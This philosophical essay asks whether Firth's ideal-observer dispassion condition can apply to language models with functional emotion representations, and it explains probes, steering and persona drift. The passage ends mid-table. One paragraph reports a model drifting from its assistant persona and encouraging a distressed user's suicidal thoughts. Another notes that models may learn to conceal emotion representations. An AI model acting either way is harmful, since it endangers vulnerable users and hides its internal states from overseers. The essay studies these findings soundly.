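# Firth's dispassion condition and functional emotion representations in language models

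## Ideal observers and language models: what the reader needs to know

According to ideal observer theory, whether a moral statement is true depends on how an imagined judge, better informed and less biased than any actual person, would react. Roderick Firth set out the best-known version in his 1952 paper "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer". He required the judge to be dispassionate, meaning roughly that it has no emotions directed at particular individuals. Chatbots now answer moral questions too, and the language models behind them may have something like emotions. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, has internal representations of emotion concepts that influence what it writes. This raises the question of whether a requirement Firth wrote for an imagined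 judge can apply to such a model.

### Firth's ideal observer

Firth wanted to explain what moral words mean. In the formula that Ben-Moshe quotes in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, to call x right is to say that "any ideal observer would react to x in such and such a way" under certain conditions. On this analysis, "Anna was wrong to break her promise" means that any ideal observer who considered what Anna did would have the reaction that goes with wrongness. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) report in *The Artificial Moral Advisor* that Richard Brandt, a philosopher who debated the theory with Firth, took the reaction to a right act to be something like a feeling of approval. If Brandt was right, an ideal observer has feelings, so Firth's requirement that the observer be dispassionate cannot mean that it feels nothing.

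Firth called his theory absolutist. As Campbell (2018) explains in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, Firth meant that moral statements contain no hidden reference to the speaker. If "wrong" meant "I disapprove of it", two people who disagreed about Anna would each be describing themselves, and both could be right. On Firth's account, they make conflicting claims about how an ideal observer would react, so at least one is mistaken.

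Taliaferro (2005), in the encyclopedia entry *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics*, separates a strong version of the theory, such as Firth's, which gives an account of what moral words mean, from a moderate version that doesn't. On the moderate version, the ideal observer's standpoint is the one people aim at when they think a moral question through and try to be impartial, learn the relevant facts and appreciate how things are for everyone involved. This weaker claim is enough for assessing an actual judge, because someone can doubt that the word "wrong" has anything to do with observers and still think that playing favourites makes a judge worse.

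Firth gave his observer six characteristics.

1. Omniscient about non-ethical facts: it knows every fact that one can know without already knowing what is right or wrong.
2. Omnipercipient: it can imagine all those facts at once, as vividly as if it were perceiving them.
3. Disinterested: it has no desires that favour some individual as that individual.
4. Dispassionate: it has no emotions that depend on who someis, as opposed to what that person is like.
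5. Consistent: it does not react one way to a case today and another way to the same case tomorrow.
6. Otherwise normal: in every other respect it is like an ordinary human being.

Most of Firth's conditions for an ideal observer remove a common source of error in human judgement. Kawall (2013) explains in *Ideal Observer Theories* that people go wrong because they believe false things, lack information, favour themselves or contradict themselves, so theorists imagine a judge without those flaws.

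Firth limits the observer's ethical input to non-ethical facts to avoid circularity. If the observer already knew which acts were wrong, defining wrongness by its reactions would explain nothing. A similar worry led Firth to require knowledge of all non-ethical facts, not only the relevant ones. In a passage that Campbell quotes, he argued that calling a fact irrelevant already means that an ideal observer would react the same way without it. To avoid this problem, Brandt proposed counting a fact as relevant if awareness of it would change the reaction of a judge who has the other traits. Firth replied with the case of a judge who knows that a man and a woman are not married but does not know that they are engaged. Learning that the man has married someone else does not change this judge's reaction, so the fact seems irrelevant, even though the man has broken a promise. Campbell thinks Brandt's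 test can be repaired by trying out the facts in every possible order. Either way, a judge's reaction to one fact can depend heavily on which other facts it knows.

Omnipercipience concerns imagination more than knowledge. Firth cited the suggestion that people fail to treat strangers like brothers largely because they cannot imagine a stranger's joys and sorrows as vividly as a brother's. However, he did not require love or compassion. He wrote that they may make someone a better person without making them a better judge. They help with judging only through the knowledge and disinterestedness that tend to come with them, and his list already includes both. For Firth, a warm manner therefore does not make someone a better judge, and whether it counts against them depends on what exactly dispassion rules out.

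### Measuring a real judge against the list

Nobody meets this description. The philosopher Jonathan Harrison, in an early commentary that Giubilini and Savulescu cite, thought it "quite certain that nothing answers to" the description, and Firth remarked that any plausible description of an ideal observer would be "a partial description of God". This doesn't refute the theory, because Firth's formula concerns how such an observer *would* react. Similarly, a physicist can work out how a ball would roll on a frictionless table, although no such table exists.

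A harder objection is that the standard is useless to real judges. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, writing about Hume's ethics, argued that people cannot take up the ideal observer's position or even begin to anticipate its reactions, so each would be left guessing from a different starting point. Kawall (2006) replies in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* that the theory is an account of what rightness is and does not commit anyone to a method for deciding cases. He points out that people don't need to echolocate to predict how a bat will behave; they only need a good way of working out what bats do. People can also move towards the ideal observer's standpoint by learning more about a case and becoming aware of their own biases.

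Kawall has human judges in mind, but part of his reply also applies to other judges. The six characteristics are separate requirements, and a judge can come close to meeting one while falling far short of another. No one can be omniscient, but a magistrate who has never met either party may well be free of emotions about particular people for the length of a hearing. We can therefore ask whether a judge is dispassionate without considering the other five characteristics. A dispassionate judge can still be wrong in case after case through ignorance. For a language model, dispassion has to be assessed separately, because if "otherwise normal" means "like an ordinary human being", a model fails the sixth requirement whether or not it is dispassionate.

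The idea of holding software to Firth's list predates today's chatbots. In 2017 Giubilini and Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral advisor", a program that would take a user's moral principles, gather the facts and recommend the option that best fits those principles. It would help someone who cares about animal welfare choose a restaurant, for instance. They described the advisor as disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but not absolutist, because its advice would vary with the user's values. Dispassion looks easy to secure in such a program, because it computes from criteria the user has supplied and nobody has built emotions into it, but language models are made differently.

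### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the network on an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people, to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A model produces all its answers this way, including its moral verdicts. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on "Paris". After a question about Anna's promise, the probability may be spread over several possible first tokens, and because the software usually picks with some randomness, the same question can get different answers on different runs.

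The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which passes through a series of layers, often dozens of them. Each layer computes something from this list and the lists for earlier tokens, then adds the result to the list. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends, activations depend on the text the model is processing. Anyone looking for emotion in a model therefore has to specify a layer and a token, and what they find depends on the conversation so far. One natural place to look is the last token before the model's reply begins, where the activations already influence the reply.

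Language models acquire representations of emotion from the text they are trained to predict. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a plain-language companion to the study by Sofroniew and colleagues, explains that an angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one, so a network that represents the writer's emotion will predict the message better. Training for prediction therefore favours such a representation without anyone having to design it, as it presumably favours representations of hunger or fatigue.

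A network fresh from this first stage can continue a text in any voice. To make a usable assistant, developers put it through post-training. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) lists what this may include:

- further training on curated conversations;
- reinforcement learning, in which a second network, itself trained on people's ratings, scores the replies and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely;
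- training against a written specification of how the model should behave.

The model is trained to answer as a character called the Assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's novel. Developers cannot specify what the Assistant does in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it learned from human writing, including patterns of emotional response. The model also represents the emotions of users and of people in stories, so an emotion concept active in the model may not be the Assistant's.

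### Directions, probes and steering

A list of numbers can be treated as a point in space. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, three fix a point in a room, and several thousand fix a point in a space that nobody can picture but that has the same geometry. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to directions in this space. The further the activations lie along a concept's direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Researchers commonly find such a direction by averaging the activations over texts that involve the concept and subtracting the average over comparable texts.

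Suppose activations had only two numbers. Their average is (4, 3) over stories about desperate characters and (1, −1) over stories about all sorts of emotions. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives the "desperate" direction, (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. At some token in a new message, the model's activations are (2, 1). To find how far they lie along the "desperate" direction, we multiply the matching numbers and add the results, which gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. At a later token the activations are (5, 5), and the same calculation gives 7. The result is called the projection of the activations onto the direction, and a probe here is a measurement of that projection. By this measure, desperation is much more strongly present at the later token.

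The same arithmetic can give a direction for a whole persona. For *The Assistant Axis*, researchers subtracted the average activations for other characters from those for the default Assistant, then tracked the projection onto this direction through conversations. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, talked with a simulated user in emotional distress. The projection moved away from the Assistant end as the conversation went on, and the model eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activations within a safe range along this direction reduced the harm.

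A probe measures only the part of an activation that lies along the probe's direction. A probe with direction (0.6, 0.8) gives a reading of 5 for the activation (3, 4) but 0 for (−4, 3), although the two activations are equally long. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) raises this problem for emotion probes, which miss anything at right angles to all the chosen directions. A high reading also does not prove that the model uses the concept. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tried to detect emotion concepts with averaged static word vectors, which are lists of numbers that stay the same whatever sentence a word appears in, and reproduced much of the evidence from probes. Some of what a probe detects may therefore be information that the words of the text carry by themselves.

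Steering remedies that second weakness because it is an intervention. The researcher adds a vector to the activations, or subtracts it, while the model is running, and compares the result with the model's undisturbed output. In the two-number example, suppose that activations have an average length of 5. Sofroniew and colleagues state steering strength relative to that average, so a strength of 0.5 means adding a vector of length 2.5 along the chosen direction. Here that vector is (1.5, 2), which turns (2, 1) into (3.5, 3) and raises the projection from 2 to 4.5. The later layers then compute with the altered numbers. If the model's verdict on Anna changes while the text stays the same, the direction influences the verdict.

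*World Properties without World Models* does not undermine the evidence from steering, since a table of word vectors has no output to steer. It is harder to establish what an emotion vector represents. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* argues that the methods used to find these vectors cannot distinguish a representation of an emotion from a representation of the situations in which people usually have it. A vector labelled "desperate" might represent desperation, or being out of time and options, and steering with it could change the model's behaviour in either case.

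## What the dispassion condition forbids

In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*, Firth allows the ideal observer to have emotions, as long as none of them is directed at a particular individual as such. This is narrower than the everyday sense of "dispassionate," which means calm or unemotional. Dispassion restricts the observer's emotions in the same way that disinterestedness restricts its desires, and together the two conditions make the observer impartial.

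### Particular and general emotions

Firth defines an emotion as particular if it depends on its object having a property that can be stated only with a proper name or a word such as "I", "this" or "now", which picks out different things depending on who says it and when. Being Anna is such a property, and so is being my doctor. Being a left-handed doctor with two children is not, however few people fit the description. An emotion is general if any object with the same describable features would arouse it equally.

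Suppose a driver reading a text message runs a red light and breaks a cyclist's leg. The cyclist's sister, Ruth, is furious, and so is Omar, a stranger who read about the crash in a newspaper. If the driver had instead hit a different cyclist of the same age, with the same injury and an equally devoted sister, Omar would be just as angry, because he is angry about reckless driving. Ruth would probably still be angry, but less so. If her anger would drop from 9 out of 10 to 5, then 4 points of it depend on the victim being "my brother". Firth's condition excludes those 4 points and allows the other 5. Real anger doesn't divide so neatly, but a person's anger can be partly particular and partly general.

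The condition doesn't limit how strong the anger can be. Omar could be shaking with rage and still meet it. A judge who was only mildly irritated would fail it if she was irritated because the victim was her brother.

Hume noticed, as Campbell reports, that another person's pain troubles us less when that person is far away. A judge whose pity fades with distance has a particular emotion, even if she has no favourites, because "far from me" contains the word "me". Hume's remedy was to judge from a general point of view that takes in how things look to many people. Francis Hutcheson, an earlier philosopher whom Campbell also discusses, described a general emotion when he wrote that we feel joy at a loving or grateful action even if it happened "in the most distant Part of the World, or in some past Age".

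Most emotion words cover both particular and general emotions, so the name of an emotion rarely settles whether the condition excludes it.

| Emotion | What the condition excludes | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Love | Love of Anna as Anna | Fondness for anyone who is kind in the way she is |
| Jealousy | Fear of losing my partner to a rival | Nothing: without "my", it is no longer jealousy |
| Hatred | Hatred of one enemy | Hatred of cruelty, whoever is cruel |
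| Compassion | Pity for a patient because she is my daughter | Pity for anyone in that much pain |
| Indignation | Outrage because the victim is one of my friends | Outrage at an injustice, whoever suffers it |

The dispassion condition usually excludes love between people. *Learning about attachments through literature*, a doctoral thesis, argues that the attachment in love or friendship is a standing state, directed at a person and expressed through other emotions. A father reading his daughter's medical report may feel no love at that moment, only fear of the disease it describes. If the same report about another child would only mildly concern him, his fear comes from his attachment to his daughter. That makes the fear particular, even though the word "fear" doesn't indicate it.

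The definition also permits some feelings that most people would not want a judge to have. A judge's contempt for redheads counts as general, because red hair can be defined without a proper name. Contempt for the French counts as particular, because being French can't be defined without naming France, but it is hard to believe that this difference matters morally. Firth's other conditions may prevent such prejudice in an ideal observer, who has no false beliefs about redheads and can imagine their lives vividly. An actual judge lacks those advantages, so showing that a judge is dispassionate doesn't show that they are free of prejudice against groups.

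The dispassion condition also doesn't rule out moods, because it forbids only emotions directed at particular individuals, and a mood such as irritability need not be directed at anyone. A magistrate who is harsh with every defendant before lunch could still be dispassionate in Firth's sense. But she fails his consistency condition if she would react more mildly to the same case in the afternoon.

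### Whether disinterestedness already does the work

Hiding people's identities from a judge is one way to make the judge impartial. The economist John Harsanyi imagined an observer with an equal chance of being any member of a society. As Campbell explains, an observer who doesn't know which member it will be can arrive at utilitarian preferences, which count everyone's welfare equally, by pursuing its own interests. Firth's observer knows every non-ethical fact, including that the cyclist is Ruth's brother, so its impartiality has to come from what it wants and feels. A judge who is fair only when names are hidden may therefore fail Firth's condition once the names are visible.

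Firth's reason for restricting both wants and feelings is less obvious. Perhaps hatred distorts judgement only because the hater wants someone to suffer. If so, a separate condition on emotions looks redundant, because disinterestedness already removes that desire.

Pål-Wallin's theory of emotion can strengthen this worry. *Affective Engagement* argues that emotions are ways of engaging with the world through which we express our cares, concerns and commitments. On that view, Ruth's extra anger expresses her care for her brother, and a judge who cared about no individual in particular would have nothing for a particular emotion to express. A disinterested judge would then automatically be dispassionate, as long as caring about someone is the same as having desires about them. That is doubtful, because someone grieving for a friend still cares about the friend but may have no desire left that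 a verdict could satisfy. The grief could nevertheless make them harsher towards the driver who killed the friend.

Emotions can also affect judgement when no desire is involved. Imagine a magistrate whom the defendant humiliated at school. She doesn't want him to lose, and would be relieved to hear that he was innocent. Yet she takes his hesitation before answering for evasion, though she takes another defendant's for nerves. Her old dislike affects what she notices and how she interprets it.

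Someone who thinks the condition redundant can answer that dislike could never mislead an ideal observer in this way, because an observer who knows all the facts already knows why the defendant hesitated. This is a good answer to the worry about factual mistakes, but a particular emotion might still affect the reaction itself. If Brandt was right that the reaction to a right act is something like a feeling of approval, then fondness for Anna is already close to the kind of feeling that is supposed to determine whether she acted rightly. A fond observer could know everything about her broken promise and want nothing on her behalf, yet react more warmly to it than to a stranger's identical one. This seems to be the best reason for keeping the dispassion condition, although it is weaker if the reaction is not a feeling.

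If emotions affect an ideal observer's reactions only through desires, the dispassion condition changes none of its verdicts, so including it does no harm. The condition would still make a difference for actual judges, who often miss and misread facts.

### Why Firth does not require love or compassion

Firth doesn't require a judge to feel love or compassion, but he doesn't forbid every form of them either. The dispassion condition rules out love for a particular person, such as Anna, but allows compassion for everyone who suffers, because that compassion can be described without naming anyone. Firth left love and compassion off his list of requirements because he thought they help a judge only through the knowledge and disinterestedness that tend to come with them.

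Love can supply knowledge, as when a loving parent notices that a child has started to limp when nobody else does. Compassion can stop a person's own comfort from counting for too much, as when a neighbour gives up a quiet evening to sit with someone who is ill. By Firth's reasoning, an observer who already knows about every limp and has no desire that favours its own comfort gains neither benefit.

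Philosophers have sometimes misremembered Firth's position. Campbell points out that R. M. Hare cited Firth for an observer who is impartial between everyone affected and "equally benevolent to them all", although Firth had considered and rejected such a requirement. Brandt was more careful and treated the benevolent observer as a second version of the theory. The confusion is understandable, because general benevolence is compatible with everything on Firth's list. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart described it as a desire for the happiness of all sentient creatures, which favours nobody in particular.

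Campbell thinks the observer should be benevolent, and defines benevolence as impartial care for the welfare of conscious creatures for its own sake. This requirement is attractive because, without it, an observer could know exactly how much a burn hurts, picture the pain vividly, have no favourites and not mind at all. Such an observer would be knowledgeable and disinterested, but it is unclear why they would disapprove of burning people.

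Firth can reply that his observer is otherwise normal, and a normal person who vividly imagines a burn minds it. Adam Smith's theory of the impartial spectator is similar. As Campbell reads him, Smith did not need to assume that the spectator is benevolent, because it becomes fond of benevolence by imagining itself in the place of the people who benefit.

The concern for others that Firth could take for granted in his observer depends on ordinary human psychology. Vivid imagination may not bring that concern with it in a judge that isn't human, so meeting the dispassion condition doesn't show that a language model has it.

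### Objections to a dispassionate judge

Brandt's exchange with Firth in the mid-1950s was mainly about relativism and which facts an observer needs to know. According to Campbell, Brandt used it to defend a relativistic version of ideal observer theory, which does not give a single standard for everyone.

Relativism is relevant to the dispassion condition because the condition does not forbid general emotions. Suppose Anna broke a promise to repay a loan because she needed the money to feed her children. One observer feels strong indignation at broken promises and mild pity for people in need. Another feels more pity than indignation. Each would feel the same way about anyone in Anna's situation, so both are dispassionate, but they may react to her in opposite ways.

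Firth can reply that an act is right only if every ideal observer would react to it in the relevant way. If ideal observers disagreed about Anna, it would be false that she acted rightly and also false that she acted wrongly. Both claims would be false regardless of who judged them, so the theory remains absolutist. But few moral statements may be true unless complete knowledge and a shared human nature lead ideal observers to agree. Nothing guarantees that actual judges will agree, so disagreement between two of them is not evidence that either has particular emotions.

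Jonathan Harrison was broadly sympathetic to Firth's theory, but in his 1956 commentary he disagreed with Firth about dispassion. He found Smith's spectator more plausible because, in Smith's theory, sympathy stirs up passion. Campbell explains that, for Smith, sympathy means sharing another person's feeling by imagining oneself in their situation, and approving of a feeling as suitable means finding that one entirely shares it. A spectator without feelings therefore couldn't approve of anything, because they couldn't share anyone's feelings.

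This is a serious objection to a judge without emotions, but much less clearly one to a judge who lacks only particular emotions. Smith's example is a mother who hears her sick baby moan and adds her own terror to what she imagines the baby feels. Her terror is particular, because she wouldn't feel it for just any child. A stranger who listens at the door and imagines their situation may feel a weaker version of their distress, and would feel it for any mother and baby in the same position. The stranger's sympathy stirs up passion, as Harrison wanted, and Firth's condition allows it.

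Rankin (2010), in *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, builds on Harrison's suggestion that the theory should be about ideal moral reactions. She describes Harrison's version as requiring dispassion, but argues that the ideal reaction must come from a passionate being, partly because passion motivates action. Her description of Harrison is hard to square with Campbell's account of the 1956 commentary, though Harrison may have meant different things by "dispassion" or changed his mind.

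The observer only reacts, so it doesn't need motivation to act. Rankin's point has more force if it concerns the people the theory is supposed to guide. *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics* raises the related problem that someone can make a moral judgement without any interest in how a hypothetical observer would respond. Yet making the observer passionate doesn't obviously help. If Ruth doesn't care what an imaginary judge thinks, she is unlikely to start caring because the judge feels strongly. And if passion does help, a general passion such as anger at reckless driving can motivate people too.

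Rankin's other reason is that a passionate judge brings ethical decisions within human grasp. This would be a strong objection to a standard that required people to feel nothing. A standard that rules out only particular emotions is easier to approach, and people approach it whenever they read in a newspaper that one stranger has cheated another and feel angry on behalf of the victim, whoever that is.

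Firth's condition applies to whoever judges, so a dispassionate judge can approve of partiality in other people. This is a reply to another complaint, that impartiality isn't always desirable. Most people would find a sister cold if she felt no more about her brother's injury than about a stranger's. A dispassionate judge could hold that sisters in general ought to be angrier when someone injures their own brothers, and so think Ruth's extra 4 points of anger entirely proper. The judge just can't feel that extra anger merely because the injured brother is the judge's own.

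Another objection is circularity. *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics* notes that impartiality is itself a moral ideal, so a theory that builds it into the observer seems to assume some of the ethics it is supposed to explain. In 1971, Harrison came to think that nobody could give the observer substantive character traits without circularity. Firth said that adding love and compassion would not be a logical mistake. His definition of dispassion withstands the objection fairly well because it contains no moral words. We can find out whether Ruth's anger depends on the victim being her brother without first deciding whether anger is justified. Moral opinions may still explain why Firth included the condition, but applying it doesn't require them.

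### The narrow and the broad reading

Some philosophers distrust feeling in ethics more generally. Mackenzie (2010), in *Emotions reflection and moral agency*, describes a common picture of emotions as passive states that we can barely control, as in the phrase "overcome by anger". She connects this picture with Kant's view that even sympathy is an unreliable foundation for morality. Kant accepted that compassion can move people to do what morality requires, but he thought an action was genuinely moral only if a rational universal principle guided it. Sentimentalists, by contrast, hold that our negative feeling about an act and our judgement that it was wrong are closely related, and that the feeling comes first (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Sentimentalism*).

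That dispute concerns whether feeling as such belongs in moral judgement, and people who call for a dispassionate judge can mean either of two things. On the *narrow reading*, a judge is dispassionate if it has no particular emotions. On the *broad reading*, a judge is dispassionate only if it has no emotions at all. Omar, who is furious about reckless driving, is dispassionate on the narrow reading but not on the broad one.

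Firth meant the narrow reading. It follows from his definition and fits the rest of his theory better, because an observer who felt nothing would hardly be like an ordinary human being in other respects. Harrison's appeal to sympathy and Rankin's case for motivation are much stronger against the broad reading than against the narrow one.

Still, the broad reading is close to what many people mean when they call software dispassionate. To show that a language model fails the condition on this reading, one would only have to show that it has any emotion at all. On the narrow reading, one would also have to show that at least one of its emotions depends on who its object is.

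## Deciding what counts as an emotion in a model, and whose it is

Before testing a language model for particular emotions, we have to decide what would count as an emotion in a model and who would have it. Giubilini and Savulescu didn't have to decide either for their artificial moral advisor, because they took it to have no emotions at all. They describe it as "unaffected by emotions", including love and compassion, and think the same is true of Firth's ideal observer. This is the broad reading of dispassion, which is stricter than Firth's own condition.

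They argue that the advisor doesn't need emotion because it only gathers information, interprets it and works out which option fits the user's principles. They also count the lack of emotion as a benefit, because people who fear an outcome tend to overestimate its probability. People who are easily disgusted are also more likely to condemn homosexuality, whether or not their disgust responds to anything morally relevant.

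Emotions are also useful, but Giubilini and Savulescu think software could serve many of the same purposes better. A flash of fear or disgust can stand in for a calculation that a person has no time to make, whereas a program can make the calculation. Emotions also draw attention to morally important features of a situation, which a program could point out directly. The advisor could even recommend anger at a deep injustice without being angry. They concede that if believing an act is right amounts to approving of it, as Hume's followers hold, the advisor can't approve of it on its user's behalf.

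This argument is reasonable for a program whose functions somebody has chosen. But a language model gets its functions from training on human writing, and it may pick up people's emotional shortcuts along with their conclusions. We have to find out whether it performs only cognitive functions.

### Four meanings of "emotion"

Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot what sentence the driver who broke her brother's leg deserves. It replies that the story makes it angry, and recommends two years in prison. Someone who says that the model is angry could mean any of four things:

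- **Felt experience:** there is something it is like for the model to be angry.
- **Causal role:** a state inside the model does what anger does in a person, such as making the recommended sentence harsher.
- **Concept representation:** the model's activations represent the concept of anger.
- **Expression:** the reply contains angry words.

People already use other mental words in more than one of these senses. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?* gives the example of "memory". A person who remembers a holiday has an experience, but people understand that a laptop's memory only stores information for later use.

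The emotion a judge expresses is a poor guide to whether the judge is dispassionate. The chatbot could tell Ruth it is sorry and then recommend the same sentence it would in any similar case, or it could write coldly and recommend a vindictive one. Sofroniew and colleagues also warn that if developers train a model not to express negative emotions, the representations of those emotions may remain and the model may learn to conceal them.

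The condition also cannot forbid representing the concept of an emotion. Firth's observer knows every non-ethical fact, including that Ruth is furious because the victim is her brother, and imagines her fury vividly. If representing a particular emotion counted as having one, the observer would have to be ignorant to be dispassionate. In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) makes the related point that a model can represent fear while attributing it to a user or a fictional character, so a representation of fear is not by itself an agent's fear.

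That leaves felt experience and causal role.

### Felt emotion or influence on the verdict

If Firth's condition concerns felt emotions, a model that feels nothing meets it automatically. So does a program that has no feelings but convicts every defendant called Anna, even though it is an extremely partial judge.

There is also no accepted way to check whether a model feels nothing, and Sofroniew and colleagues say that their findings leave the question open. Zare cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who thinks current language models probably lack several things that consciousness may require, such as a unified model of themselves. Anyone convinced by this could declare every current model dispassionate without reading any of its verdicts.

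The condition becomes a real test if it concerns influence on judgement. Suppose the chatbot recommends two years when the victim is Ruth's brother, but one year when the victim is another cyclist of the same age, with the same injury and an equally devoted sister. Suppose also that a representation of anger inside the model causes the difference. Then something that works like anger has made the verdict depend on who the victim is, so the model fails the condition whether or not it feels anything.

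Both suppositions matter. If the extra year came from another source, such as an association between the brother's name and innocence, the chatbot would still be unfair, but not because it lacked dispassion. If anger added a year in both cases, it would be a general emotion and Firth would allow it.

Firth didn't need to choose between these readings because his observer is otherwise like a normal human being, and human beings usually both feel their anger and are influenced by it. To decide which reading to apply to a model, we have to ask what purpose the condition serves.

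The best case for the felt reading starts from the wording of the condition, which concerns the emotions the observer has, not their effects. Few people would call a magistrate dispassionate if she loathed a defendant but, with great effort, gave him exactly the sentence she would give anyone else. Aristotle, whose ethics Zare applies to AI, similarly distinguished someone who does the right thing despite wanting to do otherwise from someone whose feelings agree with what they do. Kawall also quotes Brandt's remark that Firth's theory explains why moral experience seems "distinctively a union of cognition and emotion". If the observer's approval is itself a feeling, it is natural to suppose that the emotions the condition rules out are feelings too.

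The case for the influence reading starts from the observer's role in the theory. Kawall explains that the observer makes an action right through its attitudes, rather than detecting a rightness that was already there. A feeling that could never alter any of those attitudes would therefore make no difference to what is right. Firth's treatment of love and compassion fits this, because he asked only what they are worth to a judge "considered solely as a judge", in a passage that Campbell quotes. Leaving them out was unusual. Henberg (1978), in *Impartiality*, could name no other philosopher who would deny the ideal observer general benevolence. By Firth's standard, then, the reason to exclude a particular emotion is its effect on the judging.

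The influence reading seems better for this purpose, but it has to account for the magistrate. Her loathing is worrying because her effort may fail next time, perhaps without her noticing. We should therefore count an emotion as an influence if it would change her verdict in some cases, even though it doesn't change this one. A single fair verdict is then weak evidence that a judge or a model is dispassionate.

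### Whose emotion it is

Suppose Ruth first asks the chatbot for a short story in which a sister screams at a driver in court. While the model writes the sister's lines, it will probably represent anger strongly. That anger belongs to the sister, not the Assistant, just as a novelist can write a quarrel without being angry.

A representation of anger doesn't by itself show whose anger it is. Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, each with an assigned emotion, and looked at how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represented both emotions. They found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other party's. Replacing the labels "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names gave very similar directions, so neither set was specific to the Assistant. They can't rule out that their method missed representations used only for the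 Assistant. Still, people normally have their own emotions from a single first-person perspective, while this model seems to use the same representations for the emotions of the Assistant, the user and characters in a story.

The Assistant is the obvious bearer of emotion to examine when we assess a moral verdict, because it is the character that gives the verdict. If Ruth asks the model to answer as a vengeful sister, the answer will be partial, but that partiality is part of the role she requested. Similarly, Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor favours a particular individual only if its user instructs it to.

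We can't ignore the other characters, however, because one network produces them all. Suppose Ruth asks for the sentence after the model has finished the story, and it recommends three years instead of two. The sister's anger may have carried over into the Assistant's answer. The driver has the same complaint about the longer sentence whether the anger began as the sister's or the Assistant's. But if the story would have lengthened any driver's sentence, the anger would be closer to a mood than to a particular emotion.

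*The Assistant Axis* found that models can drift away from the Assistant character during a conversation, so the character that answers Ruth's fiftieth message may differ from the one that answered her first.

Firth's condition therefore applies to the Assistant's verdict, but any emotion the network represents could be influencing that verdict. A network might be dispassionate when it speaks as the Assistant and fail the condition badly in other roles, so calling a network dispassionate makes little sense without saying which character is answering.

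### Functional emotions and character simulation

Sofroniew and colleagues say a model has *functional emotions* when it expresses itself and behaves as a person under some emotion would, and internal representations of that emotion help to produce the behaviour. They use the term without taking a position on whether the model experiences anything. They point out that human emotion also involves the brain, the body and subjective feeling, and that a language model has no heart rate or hormones, but they think these differences may not matter for understanding what the model will do. The Transmitter's essay suggests that a word other than "emotion" would prevent confusion, but notes that good alternatives are hard to find.

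Sofroniew and colleagues accept most of the sceptic's description of the model as simulating a character, using what it learned from stories and conversations about how angry people talk. They found the representations already present before post-training. But they disagree that the model is only simulating, because it does its work by playing the Assistant, so whatever it uses to model characters helps determine what it does. Their evidence is that steering with emotion vectors changes the Assistant's choices.

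When an actor playing a judge passes a harsh sentence in a rage, nobody goes to prison. But if a court adopted the sentence, it would not help the defendant to learn that the rage was part of the role. People who act on a chatbot's advice are in a similar position, and on the influence reading this is enough for Firth's condition to apply to the Assistant. It doesn't show that anything in the model feels anger, and Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that it does.

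### Whether emotions must reorganise processing

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) object to the word "functional" itself. They argue that Sofroniew and colleagues credit emotions with two functions, categorising situations and shaping outputs, and leave out most of what emotions do. They don't object that a model lacks feelings or a body, and they point out that a crowd facing a common threat can be collectively afraid although the fear isn't located in any single body.

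For Goldenberg and Gross, an emotion is first of all an interpretation of a situation. The same event may frighten one person and excite another, depending on whether it seems relevant to their concerns and within their control. Claude responds flexibly to context, which they count in its favour. But they are suspicious of the finding that each emotion has one consistent direction, because brain studies have generally failed to find a consistent pattern for fear or anger. A stable "afraid" vector therefore looks to them more like a representation of the word's meaning than a state of fear.

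Goldenberg and Gross may be right that the vectors represent meanings, but the vectors' consistency is poor evidence for it. Each vector is an average over many stories, so the method would give a single direction for fear even if its instances varied a great deal. The brain studies also compare many people, while all the vectors come from one network.

Goldenberg and Gross also require that an emotion reorganise how someone thinks and acts. A frightened person's attention narrows to the threat, their decisions speed up and their body prepares to move, and these changes last for a while. Goldenberg and Gross regard such changes as part of the fear. They argue that every run of a language model's network has the same fixed structure, and that a representation of fear therefore affects the output only as any other feature of the context does.

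A fixed structure doesn't settle the matter, though. Networks of this kind have a mechanism, also called attention, that uses the activations to set how much each earlier token contributes to the current computation. A change in the activations can therefore change which parts of a case the network draws on. A model can also reason for longer before it answers. Sofroniew and colleagues found vectors such as "unsettled" and "hysterical" active while the model repeatedly rechecked its answers in a long chain of reasoning. They didn't show that the vectors caused the rechecking, but experiments could test whether they do.

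If Goldenberg and Gross are right, current models have no emotions and so trivially meet Firth's condition on both the narrow and the broad reading. The two-year sentence would still be no fairer. "Dispassionate" would be the wrong word for what the model lacked, and we would need a separate condition to rule out whatever added the extra year.

Their requirement is still useful for assessing a judge. The magistrate whose old dislike distorts how she reads a defendant's hesitation has the kind of emotion they describe. That emotion could affect every later step of her reasoning, and would be harder to correct than one that only added a year to the defendant's sentence at the end.

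### When an emotion belongs to an agent

Unlike Goldenberg and Gross, Zare thinks current models have a limited form of functional emotional organisation. To make clear what is in dispute, she separates three questions about an emotional state: what it feels like, what causal role it plays, and how it relates to other such states. Evidence about one doesn't answer the others. For example, steering can show that a representation of anger affects a verdict without showing that the model feels angry.

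She then sorts systems into three levels.

| Level | What the system has | What this means for emotion |
|---|---|---|
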